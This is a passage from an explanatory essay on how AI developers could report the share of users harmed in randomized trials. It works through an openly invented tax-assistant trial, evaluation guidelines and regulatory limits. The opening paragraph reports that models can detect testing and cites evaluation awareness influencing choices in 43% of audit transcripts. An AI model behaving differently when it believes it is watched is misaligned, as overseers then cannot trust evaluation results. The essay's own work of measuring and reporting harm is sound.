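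The other figures are rates of good or bad replies, not outcomes. These rates may not carry over to real use, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) quotes a finding from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card that this awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, and criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

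Companies could make these tests more informative without recruiting anyone. On the suicide and self-harm test without a system prompt, the share of appropriate conversations rose from 54% for Claude Mythos 5 to 60% for Mythos 5.1. If both models faced the same scenarios, the newer one could have done worse in anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. Anthropic could replace this range with a count by running each scenario several times with each model and identifying those in which the newer model did reliably worse. Because the count would cover scenarios rather than people, a company would still have to randomize users to learn how many of them a model harms.

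### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

Researchers who do randomize users can follow *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. None of its 33 guidelines calls for bounds on the share harmed, but several cover the information needed to calculate them. The paper recommends publishing each group's mean (the success rate, for a yes-or-no outcome), standard deviation and number of participants. It also recommends deciding before the analysis how large an effect has to be to matter in practice, and recording participants' experience and testing their performance before randomizing them.

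The most relevant guideline, on harms, recommends listing possible harms in advance, such as over-reliance and loss of skill, measuring them the same way in both groups, and reporting all of them by group whether or not the difference is statistically significant. It also treats a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm. Readers can work out the range for each harm from results reported this way.

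Two other guidelines recommend reporting the range and variance of individual effects. An ordinary trial cannot measure either, because each person appears in only one group, and the guidelines don't explain how else to obtain them. They also write the variance as τ², which in meta-analysis usually stands for differences in the average effect between studies. Researchers might therefore report differences between studies or subgroups, which readers might mistake for differences between people. Reporting the smallest and largest variance that the two groups' results allow would be more accurate.

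The guidelines recommend testing whether the effect differs between subgroups, because separate tests in every subgroup produce more false alarms. But such a test would find a difference between a gain of 5 points in one group and 15 in another, although neither group loses on average. The report therefore also has to include each group's own results, because the lower bound on the share of users harmed depends on them.

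The guidelines offer a template sentence for the main claim, with blanks for the population, the kind of AI access, the alternative it was compared with, the estimated change with its confidence interval, and the study period. The template requires researchers to name the alternative, which many reports leave vague. Because the estimated change is an average, a second sentence could give the smallest and largest share of participants whom the system may have made worse off, and how large a loss counts as being worse off.

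### From an average to a full report

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant that helps people complete their tax returns, and 6,000 of its customers take part in a trial. A random half use the assistant. The other half use a search engine and the tax authority's website. Accountants who do not know which group a return came from check every one, and they count it as correct if no mistake costs the customer $200 or more. All the figures are invented. Reported as an average, the result fits in one sentence:

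> The assistant raised the share of correct returns by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 3.1 to 6.9).

A reader can infer from this sentence only that the assistant harmed between 0% and 47.5% of customers. The company could improve on it in six steps. The first requires no extra work, but the last may take months.

1. **Publish each group's result.** The success rates were 71% without the assistant and 76% with it. Only 24% of customers made a costly mistake with the assistant, so the upper bound falls from 47.5% to 24%.
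2. **Fix the harm threshold in advance.** The company has to choose the $200 threshold before anyone checks the returns. It should also set a second one for severe mistakes, here $5,000.
3. **Record what predicts the outcome.** One question at sign-up about sources of income is enough to narrow the range to between 2% and 18%. The guidelines recommend recording experience because it may change how much the AI helps, but for the bounds it can be enough that a characteristic predicts who would file a correct return.
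4. **Give the range with its sampling error.** With three types of income, this requires only counting and a standard formula. With many characteristics, the company would need a statistician and a method such as the one Kallus developed.
5. **Add single estimates only beside their assumptions.** The company has to defend each assumption, or pay for a further study in which the same people complete several practice returns with and without the assistant.
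6. **Follow up any group that loses on average.** Someone has to find out what went wrong, correct it and test the new version on new customers.

The table shows the results by source of income. The company recruited the three groups in the same proportions as among its customers.

| Source of income | Share of customers | Correct without the assistant | Correct with it | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
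| Wages only | 50% | 90% | 95% | 0% to 5% |
| Wages and investments | 30% | 60% | 75% | 0% to 25% |
| Self-employment | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% to 40% |
| All customers | 100% | 71% | 76% | 2% to 18% |

With this table beside it, the full report could read as follows.

> In one filing season, 76% of customers who used the assistant filed a correct return, compared with 71% of those who used a search engine and the tax authority's website, an average gain of 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 3.1 to 6.9). The assistant caused between 2% and 18% of customers to make a mistake costing $200 or more that they would otherwise have avoided, or between 0.9% and 19.3% with sampling error. It saved between 7% and 23% from such a mistake. For an assistant that made no difference to anyone, the range for the share harmed would have been 0% to 25%. The trial cannot narrow these ranges further.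 If customers' results with and without the assistant are unrelated within each income group, the assistant harmed 12.4% of customers. If the correlation is 0.5 in each group, it harmed 5.3%. The trial cannot test either assumption. Self-employed customers did worse with the assistant on average, so the company is reviewing their conversations and will not offer them the assistant until a new version has passed a further trial. Twelve of the 3,000 customers with the assistant (0.4%) and nine of the 3,000 without it (0.3%) made a mistake costing $5,000 or more. The assistant therefore caused such a mistake for at most 0.4% of customers, or 0.7% allowing for chance, but the trial was too small to show whether it made these mistakes more or less common.

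These five paragraphs and one table would fit on a page. Almost everything in them comes from data the company had already collected to calculate the average.

Among the 600 self-employed customers with the assistant, 420 made a costly mistake, compared with 360 of the 600 without it. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the assistant caused at least 60 of the 420 mistakes. Nobody can tell which ones, so reviewers following up have to look for patterns. The trial guidelines recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, which might show, for example, that the assistant rarely asks about business expenses.

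### What each position would change

Researchers who disagree about the share harmed could still use most of the same report.

| Part of the report | Report bounds only | Aim for a single estimate | Compare distributions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates in each arm | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Results by source of income | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Mistakes costing $5,000 or more | Keep both the rates and the upper bound | Keep both the rates and the upper bound | Keep only the rates |
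| Range for the share harmed | Keep as the main finding on harm | Keep as a check on the estimate | Strike out |
| 12.4% and 5.3% | Strike out | Keep, and defend one of them | Strike out |
| What to add | More characteristics that predict a correct return | Practice returns by the same people with and without the assistant | The full distribution of costs, and how bad each outcome is |

Kallus would omit the single estimates because the data are equally consistent with 12.4% and 5.3%. A supporter of single estimates could reply that readers will otherwise settle on the midpoint, 10%, which no evidence supports. The sample report gives two estimates, each based on a different assumption about the correlation, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on it. This is a reasonable compromise as long as neither number appears in a headline without its assumption.

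Dawid and Senn would object to the whole second paragraph because no count of customers could confirm it. Other readers would lose little if the company removed it, since they could calculate the range from the table. Removing the table as well would matter more, because all three positions depend on the success rates in each group. All three would also lead the company to act on the result for self-employed customers, so publishing the table is more urgent than settling how to describe the share harmed.

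### Rewriting common claims

Evaluators can misstate a result by applying an average to everyone, or by drawing conclusions about users when they tested only replies. The table gives wordings that fit the data better.

| Claim | Wording that matches the data |
|---|---|
| "No evidence of harm" (the Mexican mental health app) | Severe depression was less common with the app (7.5%) than without it (10.0%). The app may have caused it in anywhere from 0% to 7.5% of women. |
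| "Users benefit" (the invented tax assistant) | Users do better on average. The assistant saves between 7% and 23% of them from a costly mistake and leads between 2% and 18% into one. |
| AI is unlikely to worsen depression in most US adults (Perlis and colleagues) | Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on average. The survey does not show how many people got better or worse because of AI. |
| Undesired responses fell by 39% (OpenAI) | Experts judged 39% fewer replies to be undesirable in difficult mental health conversations. This does not measure how replies affected people. |
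| Mental health results were "comparable" (Anthropic) | The two models did about equally well in tests. The company should add how many scenarios the new model handled worse and how many it handled better. |
| "The tax assistant harms 18% of users" (an invented critic) | The trial shows that the assistant harms at least 2% of users and cannot rule out 18%. |

The statement "no evidence of harm" is often literally true, but it can be true whether the system could have harmed up to 1% of users or up to 45%. Readers need the upper bound to distinguish these cases. Small trials are also more likely to support the statement, because they provide less evidence of any effect.

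If the average effect is zero, an evaluator could write that the change made no difference to the average and then give the range for the share of users harmed, since Kallus objects to calling such a change "harmless".

Any claim about "most" users requires its own calculation. For the tax assistant, the claim that most customers were no worse off is justified because at most 18% were worse off, but the claim that most benefited is false because at most 23% did.

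### Alarm, selective reporting and privacy

Publishing a range carries risks. A newspaper could turn "2% to 18%" into a headline that an AI tax assistant may harm one customer in five. For comparison, the sample report also gives the range for an assistant with no effect, which is 0% to 25%. Readers who keep seeing ranges such as 0% to 60% may also learn to skip them. An evaluator can reduce this risk by putting severe outcomes and losing groups first and moving the widest ranges to an appendix. Leaving the range out can also mislead, since many readers take an average gain to mean that nobody lost.

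Testing many outcomes in a trial also gives researchers many chances to find the result they want. The trial guidelines give the example of a study that tests 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups. If the AI had no effect on any outcome, these 48 tests at the usual 5% level would still produce 2.4 false findings on average. About half of those would look like harm and the rest like benefit, so a critic or a developer could publish only the findings that suited them.

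The guidelines recommend naming one main outcome in advance. For harm, it would be better to name two, one common and one severe, because the upper bound depends heavily on the threshold for harm. In the tax trial, that bound falls from 18% to 0.4% when the threshold rises from $200 to $5,000. Results for other outcomes, including null results, belong in an appendix.

Detailed tables can threaten privacy. Twelve customers who used the assistant made a mistake costing $5,000 or more. If the company divided them by income, age and region, some cells would contain a single person, whom a neighbor might recognize. The company can avoid this by merging groups. Merging may widen the range, but in the tax trial, the company could combine its two groups of wage earners and the range would still be 2% to 18%.

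Publishing individual records is riskier. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details before placing the records in a public archive, and letting participants consent separately to different uses of their data. For records of suicidal thoughts or debts, removing names may not be enough to protect participants. An outside statistician could instead analyze the records on the company's computers and publish only the success rates in large groups and the two ends of the range.

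The most serious objection is that a developer can choose a comparison that makes its product look good. Suppose the company had compared its assistant with no help, and that 80% of people with only wages, 45% of those with investments and 25% of the self-employed would file a correct return without help.

| Alternative to the assistant | Average gain | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine and official website | 5 points | 2% to 18% |
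| No help | 17.5 points | 0% to 15% |

Both rows describe the same assistant. When it is compared with no help, the average gain is more than three times as large, and the proof of harm disappears because self-employed customers now gain 5 points. No statistical method can correct for the choice of comparison. The guidelines require researchers to justify that choice and to disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing. A stricter rule would require them to compare the system with whatever most people would use if it did not exist, as established by a survey before the trial.

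### Limits for deployment

Kallus developed the bounds partly to flag changes that may harm many people. A company or regulator could also set a limit on the share harmed, stating the outcome, threshold and alternative in advance. An evaluator would then compare that limit with the range between the bounds, including sampling error.

- If the whole range is below the limit, the system meets it.
- If the whole range is above the limit, the company has to change the system, restrict it or withhold it.
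- If the limit falls inside the range, the trial does not show whether the system meets it.

If the limit is 10%, the tax assistant's range of 0.9% to 19.3% does not show whether the share of customers harmed exceeds it. Enrolling more customers would not settle this, because the range without sampling error also includes 10%. The rule therefore has to state who bears the burden of proof.

If the company had to prove that the share harmed is below 10%, an assistant that did nothing would fail too, because its range in this trial would be 0% to 25%. When mistakes are common, a limit on the upper bound mostly tests how hard the task is. A 10% limit for each group would also deny the assistant to customers with both wages and investments, who gain 15 points on average, because it could harm up to 25% of them.

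Limits on the upper bound work much better for rare and severe outcomes. Suppose the rule allows the assistant to cause a mistake costing $5,000 or more for at most 1% of customers, and the upper bound, allowing for chance, is 0.7%. The assistant passes, and the regulator gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on any assumption about how customers' outcomes with the assistant relate to their outcomes without it.

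For common outcomes, the lower bound on the share of users harmed is a better trigger for action than the upper bound. A rule could require action whenever the lower bound is above zero after allowing for sampling error. The tax assistant, with a lower bound of 0.9%, meets this test. If the company stops offering the assistant to the self-employed, the average gain across all customers rises from 5 to 7 points and the upper bound falls from 18% to 10%. Because the average gain rises, even a regulator that gives harm no extra weight could reasonably require this change.

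Companies could evade a rule based on the lower bound by collecting less data. If the company had not asked about income, the lower bound would have been zero. If it had enrolled 600 customers instead of 6,000, the margin of error would have been about 3.4 points, too wide to prove any harm. The rule therefore has to specify which characteristics companies must record and how small the margin of error must be.

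A limit on the share of users harmed also has to specify whom to count. After the company withdraws the assistant from the self-employed, the upper bound on the share harmed is 10% of all customers but 12.5% of those who can still use it. A company could lower the figure by counting people it never offers the system to, so the limit should apply to the share harmed among people who are offered the system.

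When the limit falls inside the range, a regulator could allow a staged release, in which the company offers the system to some users chosen at random and keeps measuring both groups. This could detect severe mistakes that a trial of 6,000 people would miss, though it would still leave a range for common ones. The company would need to repeat the comparison after major updates. It should also keep some users on the original alternative where ethical, because the shares harmed by successive versions do not add up to the share harmed overall.
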